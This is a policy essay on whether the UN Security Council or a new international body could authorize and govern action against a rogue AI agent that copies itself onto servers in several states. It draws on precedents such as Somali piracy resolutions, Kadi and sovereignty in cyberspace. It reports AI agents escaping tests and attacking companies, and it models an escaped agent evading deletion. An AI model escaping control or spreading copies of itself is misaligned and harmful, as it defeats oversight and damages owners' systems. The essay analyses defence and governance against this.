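Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has rejected international control of AI three times in a year, in much the same terms. At the Council's debate in September 2025, the United States said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". It also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. In February 2026, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and complained that UN forums kept up an atmosphere of fear, as reported in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

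By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of their tests and attacked real companies. The United States had softened its wording a little, but its position had not changed. Kratsios warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which at least accepts that there may be dialogue. The day before, President Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His government was nevertheless discussing with China a way to exchange warnings about AI incidents, so it objects less to talking to a rival than to letting an international body decide.

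The policy may not outlast the administration. CSIS points out that the United States endorsed international AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and that under President Biden it joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. But a permanent member keeps its veto when its policy changes, so any arrangement that depends on American goodwill in the Council has to keep that goodwill under every later president.

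In 1946 the United States, which had the lead in nuclear weapons, proposed international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The positions have more or less reversed with AI, as the United States has the lead but refuses international control, while China is in favour, at least in speeches. In both cases each government's view fits its interests fairly well. Baruch's plan would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build a bomb, and the Trump administration thinks that controls on AI would slow American companies and help China catch up.

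Support elsewhere is broad. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that week's General Assembly debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about weak support applies here, since most of these governments have no advanced AI developers to restrain and would give up little.

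### A threat with no state behind it

A rogue AI might not divide the permanent members as atomic bombs did. Nobody in 1946 doubted that a Soviet bomb would serve the Soviet Union, but an AI that obeys no one would serve no government. Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "that none of its members would choose", and the Council has sometimes acted quickly and unanimously against such threats.

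Piracy off Somalia is the best example. Pirates attacked more than a hundred ships there in 2008, and Somalia's weak transitional government could not stop them. On 2 June the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1816 under Chapter VII. It allowed states working with that government, for six months, to enter Somali territorial waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates. Resolution 1851, adopted unanimously in December, allowed operations on Somali land for a year, again at the government's request.

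All five permanent members sent warships, including China, whose navy had not carried out a mission so far from home in modern times. Attacks by Somali pirates peaked at 237 in 2011 and fell to 15 in 2013. The navies deserve some of the credit, though shipowners had also begun to hire armed guards.

The pirates threatened everybody's trade, and no government backed them. The same would be true of an AI agent that stole money from companies in several countries.

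But the Council kept its 2008 authorization narrow. Somalia had asked in writing for help. Some governments worried about foreign navies in their own waters, so the Council limited the resolutions to Somalia and specified that they created no general rule. Navies could already seize pirate ships on the high seas, and resolution 1816 let them continue the chase into a strip of Somali coastal water twelve nautical miles wide.

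Computing has no equivalent of the high seas, because every server is in some country or at least belongs to someone under a country's jurisdiction. The Council would therefore have no existing right to extend.

Even a rogue AI with no state behind it was developed in some country. Investigators would want the developer's records, which are subject to that country's law and may contain trade secrets or classified work. They might also want the model's weights, to run it in isolation and test ways of stopping it. The developer's government could regard those weights as a strategic asset and refuse to let a rival's experts near them. The servers also hold other customers' data. A permanent member could object to each kind of access without defending the AI itself.

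If the pirates had sailed from a port in China or the United States, the Security Council would not have authorized foreign marines to pursue them ashore. The country's own government would have arrested them, and other countries would have had to trust it to complete the arrests.

The analogy is weaker still when the system belongs to a permanent member's armed forces. No one else could help contain it until that member's government admitted that it existed, and the government might well prefer to deny that it had escaped.

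National rivalry doesn't always stop a company from defending itself with AI from its country's main rival. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the American company Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against agents from OpenAI, another American company, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. But Hugging Face chose the tool itself and used it to protect its own systems. A Council order to admit a foreign AI service would be a very different matter for the government concerned.

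Going by the piracy resolutions, the Council could act fairly quickly in the invented case if C and D asked for help. It could authorize the foreign AI service to enter servers in those two states for a fixed period and a single purpose. A and B would have little reason to object, since the agent is a nuisance to them as well. If the draft resolution also covered their own servers, A would probably reply that its company had the problem under control, and B that its own agencies could do the work. Neither claim would be absurd, because both governments are far better equipped to police their servers than Somalia was to police its waters.

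A single surviving copy could undo this work, so the Council could try to coordinate the removal. A and B would delete the copies on their own territory at an agreed hour, the foreign service would do the same in C and D, and an independent technical body would compare the results with its list. Both permanent members would keep foreigners off their machines, and the other governments would get rid of the agent. A and B would have to concede far less than the Baruch Plan required of the Soviet Union.

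The other governments would still depend on A's honesty. Suppose A kept a copy for study, or because an agent that can evade capture might be useful one day. A could veto any Council order to search its servers. If that copy escaped too, the other governments would have to live with it or act against a nuclear power without Council authorization, which is roughly the position the British commentary of 1945 described.

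## Consent: who is bound and whose machines may be entered

Somalia's government asked for help against pirates, so the Council could send in foreign navies without overriding anyone. When no such invitation exists, the Council relies on Article 25 of the Charter, which binds members even to decisions they oppose or that are made when they have no seat on the Council.

A state gives general consent once, when it joins the UN. Specific consent is a government's agreement to a particular action on its territory, which it can limit or withdraw. The difference matters for AI-based defence because a service that disables software abroad will usually have no time to ask for specific consent.

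### What joining the UN commits a state to

Under Article 25, only the Council's decisions bind members, so lawyers look for "decides" in a resolution rather than "urges" or "calls upon". In its 1971 Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice held that decisions outside Chapter VII can also be binding, depending on their wording and the discussions that led to them. The Council seldom cites the article. A United Nations survey of its practice found only four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 that did so explicitly, and in three of them the Council reminded Iraq of its obligations.

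Members promise to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Some lawyers take this to mean that a decision beyond the Council's powers binds nobody. States have occasionally acted on their own view of what they owe the Council. In 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the Council's ban on flights to Libya unless Britain and the United States agreed to try the suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing in a neutral country. The two governments agreed that August. General consent to the Council's decisions seems to last only as long as enough states think it uses its powers fairly.

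Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which keeps the UN out of domestic affairs, would normally protect a state's control over its own data centres. Its exception covers only "enforcement measures" under Chapter VII, so mediation and recommendations don't qualify. Article 2(5) also requires members to assist the UN in any action it takes and to give no help to a state that is the target of enforcement.

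Peacekeeping depends on the specific consent of the host state. In May 1967 Egypt told the UN force on its border with Israel to leave. The Secretary-General, U Thant, withdrew it, and war broke out within three weeks. Action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter does not need this consent. In 2011 the Council authorized air strikes to protect civilians in Libya over the objections of Libya's government.

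The Council now gives many peacekeeping missions some Chapter VII powers, which don't legally require the host's consent, but in practice the missions still need the host's roads, airports and visas. When Mali demanded in June 2023 that some 13,000 UN troops and police leave, the Council ended the mission two weeks later. An AI service working remotely would need none of these. Short of disconnecting its own networks, a host government would have little practical leverage over the operator, so its legal right to refuse would matter more.

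### Laws for every state

For most of its history the Council gave orders about particular conflicts. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it took the new step of ordering every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them shelter and tighten border controls. It adopted the order, Resolution 1373, unanimously in a meeting of a few minutes. Much of the text came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified.

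The resolution had no end date and did not define terrorism. Each government supplied its own definition, and some used the new powers against political opponents. Governments still disagree about what counts as terrorism. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), Council members were due to issue their first joint statement on terrorism in five years in September 2026, 25 years after the resolution, following reportedly tense talks about which groups to mention and what to say about new technology.

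Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. It ordered all states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard and account for related materials, and to control exports.

Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed the first of these resolutions in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002). Treaties take years to negotiate and bind only the states that ratify them, whereas the Council can bind every state at once. Szasz thought the new tool would benefit the world if the Council used it prudently. In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), Stefan Talmon also accepted that the Council may impose general and abstract duties, but only to deal with threats to the peace and only as far as necessary.

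Other lawyers think this goes beyond what states agreed to. Matthew Happold argued in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003) that Chapter VII lets the Council respond to specific situations but not write permanent rules for all states. India and Pakistan raised similar objections before the vote on resolution 1540, although Pakistan voted for it. They objected that fifteen states were making law for the other 176, and that the five with a veto were all nuclear powers whose own arsenals the resolution did not restrict.

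The objection is strong, because a state that joined the UN in 1945 accepted an emergency body for stopping wars, and it is a stretch to say that it also accepted a legislature. The best answer is probably the practical one that, when a danger can come from any country, a treaty that a few states decline to join leaves open the gap it was meant to close.

Compliance with resolution 1540 suggests how much such an order achieves. States had six months to report on their laws, and fewer than half met the deadline. By 2022, about 185 of 193 states had submitted at least one report. But the reports list laws, and the Council committee that reads them can't easily tell whether customs officers apply those laws. Many states still have large gaps, especially on biological materials, often because they lack money and trained staff. The committee offers help and doesn't punish anyone. In 2022 the Council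 extended its mandate by ten years.

A similar resolution for AI could order every state to:

- make it a crime to release, or knowingly host, an AI system that copies itself onto other people's machines;
- require developers to protect the weights of their most capable models and report escapes within hours;
- require cloud companies to check who is renting large amounts of computing power and to keep records for investigators;
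- give one national office the legal power and the staff to disconnect a server at any hour.

The last of these would help most. If C and D in the invented case had such offices, they could remove the copies themselves, and fewer foreign operators would need to enter anyone's machines. A UN directory of government contacts for cyber incidents is a start. According to Security Council Report, 121 states had named a contact by January 2026 and 72 had not. Naming a contact does not give anyone the power to shut down a machine, however, and an agent looking for servers would do best in the countries that were slow to comply.

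Political conditions are also less favourable than in 2004, when resolution 1540 passed with the United States as a sponsor. The United States now rejects international control of AI. Most of the duties on developers would fall on American and Chinese companies, so this time two permanent members would be making rules mainly for their own companies.

### Kadi and the right to a hearing

The Council's orders to states often affect private people, who never consented to them. In October 2001 a Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Every state had to freeze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing, and he had nowhere to appeal.

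The European Union carried out the order through a regulation, which Kadi challenged. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had required. The European Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It did not annul the Security Council's resolution, but it annulled the EU regulation as it applied to Kadi, because he had been given no chance to defend himself and no effective court review. The judges accepted that a freeze has to come as a surprise, or the money will be gone, but they held that the authorities must give their reasons soon afterwards so that the person can contest them.

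The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and froze his assets again. The courts annulled that measure too, with the final ruling in 2013, because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations. The Security Council's committee had removed him from its list in October 2012, after eleven years.

Partly in response to such cases, the Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009. The ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the person on the list and recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation for removal has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council. Most completed cases have ended with the person coming off the list. The ombudsperson handles only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, and people under other UN sanctions have no review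 as strong.

Al Barakaat, the company that joined Kadi's case, is a closer parallel to the owner of a server. It moved money between Somalis abroad and their families, and the committee listed it in November 2001 along with three Swedish citizens who worked with it. American investigators later found no evidence that it had financed terrorism. Sweden got two of the men off the list in 2002, but the third stayed on it until 2006.

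An AI service could make the same sort of mistake within seconds, for example by identifying a hospital's backup program, which also copies itself between machines, as part of the rogue agent. Deleted records may be lost permanently, whereas a frozen bank account can be unfrozen. The European judges' reasoning still applies fairly well. The Council would not have to warn owners in advance, since a warning might reach the agent. It could require the operator to save an image of each disk before deleting anything, give the image to a third party, and tell the owner within days what it had done and why. A reviewer with technical staff could then order the data restored. Compensation would need a fund, because the UN is immune from suit in national courts.

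Without such arrangements, judges in C or D might do what the European court did and strike down the measures their governments used to carry out the Council's order. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties, but national and European judges have shown that they won't always let it override basic rights.

### Is it illegal to delete a program abroad?

Corfu Channel, the first case the International Court of Justice decided, was about removing something dangerous from another state's territory. In October 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, but also held that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. The Court feared that a right to intervene in this way would in practice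 belong to the most powerful states.

The African Union (2024) relies on that judgment in its common position on cyberspace. It holds that a state may not enforce the law on foreign territory, even against unlawful cyber activity coming from there and even if the enforcement does no harm. Many governments disagree. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects their statements.

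| Government | Does a state breach sovereignty by entering a foreign computer without permission? |
|---|---|
| African Union | Yes, however small the effects |
| China | It can; "unauthorized penetration" of another state's networks is one of its examples |
| France | Yes, if a state attacks French systems or causes effects in France by digital means |
| Denmark | Deleting data can be a breach, depending on nature, scale and effects |
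| Canada | Only if it causes significant harm or disrupts government functions; making someone reinstall an operating system probably isn't enough |
| New Zealand | Not always; states may take necessary measures against malicious actors if they destroy very little |
| United Kingdom | No such rule exists beyond the ban on intervening in a state's affairs |
| United States | Not in itself, least of all if the effects are negligible |

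The permanent members disagree about this, and so do close allies. Russia's position is somewhat different from the others. According to Security Council Report, Russia holds that existing law does not automatically apply to computer networks, which is one reason it wants a new treaty.

Legal scholars are no closer to agreement. The best-known text is the Tallinn Manual, which experts wrote at the Estonian centre's invitation. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* describes the dispute over the Manual's Rule 4, which forbids states to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, and over how to tell when an operation does so. According to *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, most of the Manual's experts would not count even planting malicious code in foreign systems as a violation. That chapter argues against judging operations by their effects alone, because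 sovereignty includes the right to decide who enters. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) makes the same point by comparison with aircraft, which cannot legally fly over a country without permission even if they damage nothing.

Governments are often less strict in practice than in their written positions. In the summer of 2019, French police took over a server in France that controlled a worm called Retadup and used it to make the worm delete itself from some 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. France published its strict position on sovereignty that September. The police didn't have to break into the infected computers, because those computers had contacted the server, but they still deleted software abroad without asking for consent.

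In 2016, the United States military removed Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries and locked the group out of its accounts. Officials argued beforehand about whether to tell the host governments. Some said the law didn't require it and that a warning might leak. They eventually notified several countries.

A lack of protest is weak evidence that states accept this kind of clean-up, even when it is harmless. Brazil warned at a UN meeting in July 2026 that a state's failure to protest does not amount to acceptance, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). A government may also fail to protest because it does not know that the operator secretly entered its servers.

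That meeting was the first full session of the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on the security of computer networks. More than 100 states have set out their legal views, alone or through a regional body, but a group of 33 states still listed sovereignty first among the questions left to discuss. China, Iran and Cuba called for new binding rules. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia did too. South Korea and Israel saw no need for such rules. Kiribati, which sent three people, told the meeting that international law is its only defence, and wanted to build up its legal expertise before negotiating a treaty.

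The forum is unlikely to settle the matter soon. It decides by consensus, which EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes as a de facto veto for every state. Its first working groups meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

### Whose consent the invented case needs

Suppose the company in the fifth state, E, is ready to delete every copy of the agent from machines in A, B, C and D. If each government consented, entering the machines would be lawful under international law, but the company might still break local computer misuse laws unless the owner or a court also approved. It would be simpler for the cloud companies to delete the copies themselves.

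| Whose agreement | Without a Council resolution | With a Chapter VII resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, permanent members | Required on the stricter view of sovereignty | Neither may veto |
| C and D | Required on the stricter view | Not required; Article 25 binds them |
| Owners of the servers | They or a court must usually agree | National law should give way, though courts may insist on a hearing afterwards |
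| E, the operator's home state | E could forbid its company to act | Same, unless the Council orders E to allow it |

If C refused consent and faced no claim of self-defence, the legality of the operation would depend on whose view of sovereignty one accepted. Under Canada's test, deleting one program from rented servers is probably too minor to be a breach. Under the African Union's, it is illegal, even though C has a duty to take feasible steps once it knows that its territory is the source of harm. The African Union also holds that only conduct attributable to a state can breach sovereignty, so a company acting alone would be committing a crime in C, but if it acted on E's instructions, E would be breaching C's sovereignty.

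If the Council passed a resolution, no government would need to decide whether entering machines abroad would otherwise be illegal. New Zealand lists Council authorization among the exceptions to territorial sovereignty. Members would do well to leave that general question out of the text. In 2021 Estonia gave up on a mere statement about cybersecurity, partly because Council members could not agree on how to describe the law. A clause saying that the resolution sets no precedent, like the one in the Somali piracy resolutions, would let Britain and China vote for the same text for different reasons.

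A and B each give or withhold specific consent by voting, so the two kinds of consent are equivalent for them. C and D gave their consent when they joined the UN and cannot give or withhold it again later.

A copy of the agent may also reach a fifth country while four governments are still drafting their permission, which would then be of little use. The Council could authorize the service to follow the agent wherever it went, which no set of separate permissions would allow. But every UN member would then have agreed to let a foreign operator into its computers before knowing whether the agent was on any of them.

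## Exclusion: who decides and who does not

Most governments that gave this general consent rarely take part in the decisions that follow from it. Of the UN's 193 members, 188 have no permanent seat on the Security Council. None of the 54 member states in Africa or the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean has one.

The 188 UN members without permanent seats compete for the ten elected seats. Africa gets three and Eastern Europe one. Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Western European and Others Group get two each. A candidate usually needs its regional group's nomination and always needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. Five seats open each year, and a member whose term is ending can't run for immediate re-election.

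If the 188 states without permanent seats took strict turns, each would serve two years in about every 38. In practice, larger states serve much more often. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) reports that between 1946 and 2001 Brazil and Japan each served 16 years, India served 12 and Liberia served one. More than fifty states have never served.

### Who writes the text

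Elected members have little influence, and the veto is only part of the reason. France, the United Kingdom and the United States write the first draft on most of the conflicts the Council deals with, a role diplomats call "holding the pen". On sensitive subjects, the five permanent members often bargain among themselves first, then show the other ten a text that is hard to change. Elected members also leave after two years, about when their diplomats have learned how the Council works. In a debate in April 2026, the Maldives asked for drafting to be shared more fairly and for better access to documents, according to a United Nations transcript.

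An informal rule requires consensus for sanctions committee decisions and the Council's formal statements, so any of the fifteen members, elected or permanent, can block them. India's ambassador, P. Harish, complained that members mostly do so without explanation, according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). But this power does not help elected members get anything adopted.

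States outside the Council have even less say. Under Article 31 of the Charter, the Council may invite a state to join a discussion that specially affects it, but the state gets no vote, and most of the bargaining takes place in closed meetings. The League of Nations, by contrast, let any member sit on its Council, with a vote, when a matter specially affected that member. Because that Council generally needed unanimity, the affected state could usually block the decision. Under the League's rule, C and D in the invented case would each have had a veto over an AI service entering their servers.

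### What a seat is worth

Governments campaign hard for elected seats, and money may be one reason. Kuziemko and Werker compared the foreign aid that developing countries received while on the Council with what they received at other times. They used American aid figures from 1946 to 2001 and UN figures from 1960 to 2001. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected every country in a given year, and regional trends.

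On average, American aid rose by 59% and UN development aid by 8% when a country joined the Council. The rise in American aid is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the rise in UN aid is not significant.

The two economists also sorted years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the years with the fewest articles, members received no extra American aid. In the years with the most, American aid to members rose by about 170% and UN aid by 53%. For a typical member, that meant an extra $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN, in mid-1990s prices.

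Donors may have been buying votes. Alternatively, a seat might have drawn attention to a poor country's needs, or a country might have won both the seat and the aid because it was becoming more active in world affairs. Kuziemko and Werker think vote buying is the more likely explanation because of the timing. Countries plan their campaigns years ahead and cannot foresee which crises will fall within their terms. Aid also rose in the year of election and returned roughly to its old level soon after the term ended, which would be odd if donors had discovered a lasting need. Among the UN agencies, the pattern was clear only at UNICEF, the children's fund, which had always had an American head.

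The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Kuziemko and Werker measured aid in logarithms and counted a year without aid as one dollar, so a first grant of any size appears as an enormous percentage rise. When they left out the years without aid, the estimated increase in American aid in busy years fell from about 170% to about 40%, and members in quiet years received significantly less than usual. They also could not show that aid changed any votes, because sponsors usually know the result before they call a vote.

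Paying states with so little voting power can make sense because even five united permanent members need four more votes. According to Voeten, a broad majority also reassures other governments more than a bare one does.

Vreeland and Dreher, who have studied the same favours, ask whether the aid helps the recipients. *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, found that states elected to the Council had slower economic growth and became less democratic than comparable states that never won a seat.

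Donors could give members of an AI body computing power or access to the best models instead of money. A poor country might then have to vote on whether to restrain the developer whose systems run its hospitals.

### One enlargement in eighty years

States without permanent seats make up 97% of the UN's membership, but they cannot give themselves permanent seats on their own. That requires amending the Charter, and under Article 108 an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

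The Council's size has changed once. As colonies in Africa and Asia became independent, UN membership grew from 51 states in 1945 to 113 in 1963. That December the General Assembly voted 97 to 11 to raise the number of elected seats from six to ten. China was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by the end of August 1965, and the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen.

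The superpowers were competing for the friendship of the newly independent states, and adding elected seats barely reduced the superpowers' own power because it created no new vetoes. A permanent member that opposes a proposal may therefore accept it later, at least when the proposal only adds elected seats.

Two permanent seats have changed hands without an amendment to the UN Charter. In October 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing instead of the one in Taiwan, and in December 1991 Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members.

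The League could add Council seats far more easily, with the Council's agreement and a majority of the Assembly, and it did so several times, but members still quarrelled over them. In 1926, when Germany was about to join with a permanent seat, Brazil demanded one too, blocked Germany's admission for some months, and left the League when the others refused. Brazil and Germany now campaign together for permanent seats on the Security Council.

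### The main reform plans

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, want permanent seats for themselves and for Africa. Uniting for Consensus, a group that Italy leads and Pakistan belongs to, opposes any new permanent seats. Several of its members are regional rivals of the four, but the group also makes the serious argument that permanent members answer to nobody because they never face re-election. African governments have held a common position, the Ezulwini Consensus, since 2005.

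| Plan | New permanent seats | Elected seats | Veto for new members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four | Yes, for its members and Africa | More | India insists on it; in 2005 the group offered to postpone it |
| Uniting for Consensus | None | More, some with longer, renewable terms | No |
| African common position | At least two for Africa | Five for Africa, up from three | Yes, for as long as the veto exists |
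| Fixed regional seats | None | Six or seven more, with longer terms renewable twice | Yes |

The last plan comes from the diplomats who chair the negotiations. *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)* (AlBanai, 2026) presents it as a compromise between the two camps. The General Assembly would elect states to represent each region on a Council of about 22, and those states would have the same powers as permanent members. India objected that states publicly opposed to the veto were now willing to give it to countries nobody had named.

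In 2024 the United States proposed permanent seats without a veto for two African states, and supported seats for India, Japan and Germany on the same terms, according to Africa Confidential's *Confidentially Speaking*. African governments reject this as second-class membership. Kenya said in the April debate that it wanted equal rights and was not defending the veto itself.

Giving new permanent members an equal veto would make it harder to authorize justified actions. In the earlier two-error model, five veto holders acting in good faith let through 59% of justified actions. Seven would let through 48%, and eleven 31%. Abstentions would reduce this effect, but a Council made fairer to Africa in this way would probably still deadlock more often.

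Henry Huiyao Wang, who heads a think tank in Beijing, tries to avoid this problem in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* (2025). He would give a seat to every member of the G20 group of large economies, which includes the European Union and the African Union. The sixteen new members would have no veto, and two-thirds of the Council together with two-thirds of the General Assembly could override a veto by a single permanent member.

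But Wang's plan would also abolish the ten elected seats. The roughly 97 states outside the G20 and both unions, including Ukraine, Iran and Pakistan, would lose any chance of a seat.

### Where the talks stand

The General Assembly agreed in 2008 to negotiate Council reform, and it has renewed the negotiations every year since. In the Pact for the Future, which it adopted in September 2024, governments agreed on parameters for reform for the first time since the 1960s, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2025). They recognized Africa as a special case and invited states to submit detailed models, aiming to combine them into one. The African states submitted theirs in April 2026.

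States still have no draft text for their negotiations on Security Council reform. United Nations' *Adopting Several Drafts, General Assembly Decides to Immediately Continue Negotiations* reports that on 28 July 2026 the Assembly decided, without a vote, to continue the talks at its next session. Japan, speaking for the Group of Four, wanted to move towards a draft, but Pakistan replied that states must agree first. IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) calls this a Catch-22, since states can hardly agree without a text to discuss. United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* quotes the 2008 decision, which asked only for "the widest possible political acceptance". India argues that its opponents have turned this into a requirement for consensus.

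Russia and China, both permanent members, are also in no hurry to reform the Council. In July, Russia warned against "presenting the desirable as possible". In October, China opposed deadlines and any hasty attempt to combine the reform models, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

The Group of Four counts 119 states that have called for more of both permanent and non-permanent seats, according to United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), a transcript of the July meeting. That is well above a simple majority of 97, but a Charter amendment needs 129 votes. Even if all 119 states agreed on which countries should get the seats, they would be ten votes short before any permanent member decided whether to ratify.

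### Founding members of an AI body

The founders of a new AI body could give themselves permanent seats, as the victors did in 1945. The five permanent members of the Security Council won their places largely because they had the armies to enforce peace, and an AI body might likewise choose the states most able to act. The table compares three ways of choosing them.

| Founding members | Who they would be | Who would be left out | How the choice would age |
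|---|---|---|---|
| Victors of 1945 | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | India, Japan, all of Africa and Latin America, and most chip suppliers | It is already dated, and a declining power keeps its seat |
| Homes of the leading AI developers | The United States and China | The other 191 UN members | Fast, if another country catches up or strong models become cheap to build |
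| Holders of the chip supply chain | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States | China, at least for the most advanced chips, and most states that host data centres | Over some years, as others build factories or find ways to need fewer chips |

The 1945 list of permanent members has the advantage that it already exists, and it includes the two leading AI powers. But it also gives Russia a veto unrelated to its strength in AI.

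A two-member council could decide fastest, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed one. According to CSIS, China has warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Other governments could reasonably make the same objection to a council of only China and the United States.

The main chip suppliers have a different kind of power, since any one of them could slow a developer down by refusing to sell. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes with them, and Japan supplies specialized chemicals and equipment.

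But a refusal to sell takes months or years to have much effect, and it doesn't affect chips already in data centres. The agent in the invented case rents existing servers, so the suppliers could not stop it. Their power is more useful to a body that limits who may build dangerous AI than to one that responds to emergencies.

Taiwan's government held a permanent seat and a veto until 1971, and now it has no UN seat. China would oppose giving it one. A body outside the UN could include Taiwan more easily, as the World Trade Organization did in 2002, when it admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" weeks after admitting China. China accepted that label in a trade body, but it would probably resist Taiwan's membership much harder in a body that could authorize action on other states' territory.

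Founders could instead write a rule that updates the membership. For example, the outgoing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency each year designates the ten states most advanced in atomic technology to its next board, along with leading states from regions those ten leave out. ISS Africa's *UN Security Council* proposes something similar for the Council, where "Global Powers" would get automatic seats with extra votes but no veto.

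A rule that gives seats to the states that are home to the most capable AI would go out of date more slowly than a list of named states, though the members would have to agree on how to measure who is ahead. It would also have the perverse effect of giving governments another reason to race for the most capable AI.

### The companies that supply the systems

The great powers commanded their own armies in 1945, but companies own most of today's leading AI systems. CSIS describes the American companies as "gatekeepers of the technology". A government with a seat on an AI body could provide that body with a working AI service only if it could order or pay a company to supply one. In the invented case, the useful company is based in E, which might not qualify for a seat under any of the three criteria.

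Companies could have votes of their own. Since 1919 each member of the International Labour Organization has sent four delegates, two from its government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. An AI body could give developers and cloud companies seats in the same way.

A developer voting on its own escaped agent would have at least as strong a conflict of interest as its home government would. It seems wiser to let companies advise, and to contract with them for services in advance, without giving them a vote. They would still have influence, because a body that relied on two or three suppliers would have strong reason not to offend them.

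### A small body or a broad one

A small body can keep secrets, and its members can know one another's positions well. If its members are the states that hold the systems, it can also carry out its decisions. But size may matter less for speed than people suppose. The fifteen-member Council adopted resolution 660 on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in the model, deadlock appears to depend more on the number of vetoes than on the number of seats.

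States outside a small body could refuse its inspectors, ignore its orders or build AI systems of their own. According to the Stimson Center, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism" at the Council's September 2025 debate on AI, and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for new technology. Even a small country's refusal could matter, because a self-copying program can survive if there is one place where nobody will remove it.

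The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence both for and against the idea that exclusion leads states to arm themselves. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. But India had also lost a war to China in 1962 and seen China test a bomb two years later, so it had reasons besides exclusion. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which also helped protect them. Nearly all other states have accepted the treaty's unequal terms, and in return they got help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either.

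Governments will apparently accept exclusion if they get enough in return. An AI body could offer the states outside it its defensive services and the technical staff to run them, which would probably win more cooperation than an elected seat once in 38 years. The offer would have to be dependable, because outsiders would have a reason to build their own services if members could switch these off during a dispute.

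The body could also bring back a weaker form of the League's rule, under which a state would get a vote, but no veto, on any action in which an operator would enter its machines. C and D could then argue for limits on the foreign AI service before it arrived. They would need officials ready to vote at any hour, and A could still defeat them if it had a veto.

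## Who carries out an authorized action, and how it ends

The Security Council has no troops, ships or aircraft of its own. When it authorizes force, it depends on governments willing to fight, which keep command of whatever they send. A body that authorizes AI-based defence would depend on the operators of the AI systems in much the same way, so it matters how much control the Council has kept over states acting in its name.

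### The forces of Article 43

The UN's founders originally planned for a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, to direct forces supplied by member states. In Article 43 of the Charter, every member promises to make armed forces available to the Council "on its call", under agreements that fix their numbers, type and readiness. Article 45 adds air-force units that members would hold ready for urgent action. A state without a seat on the Council could take part in decisions about using its own troops.

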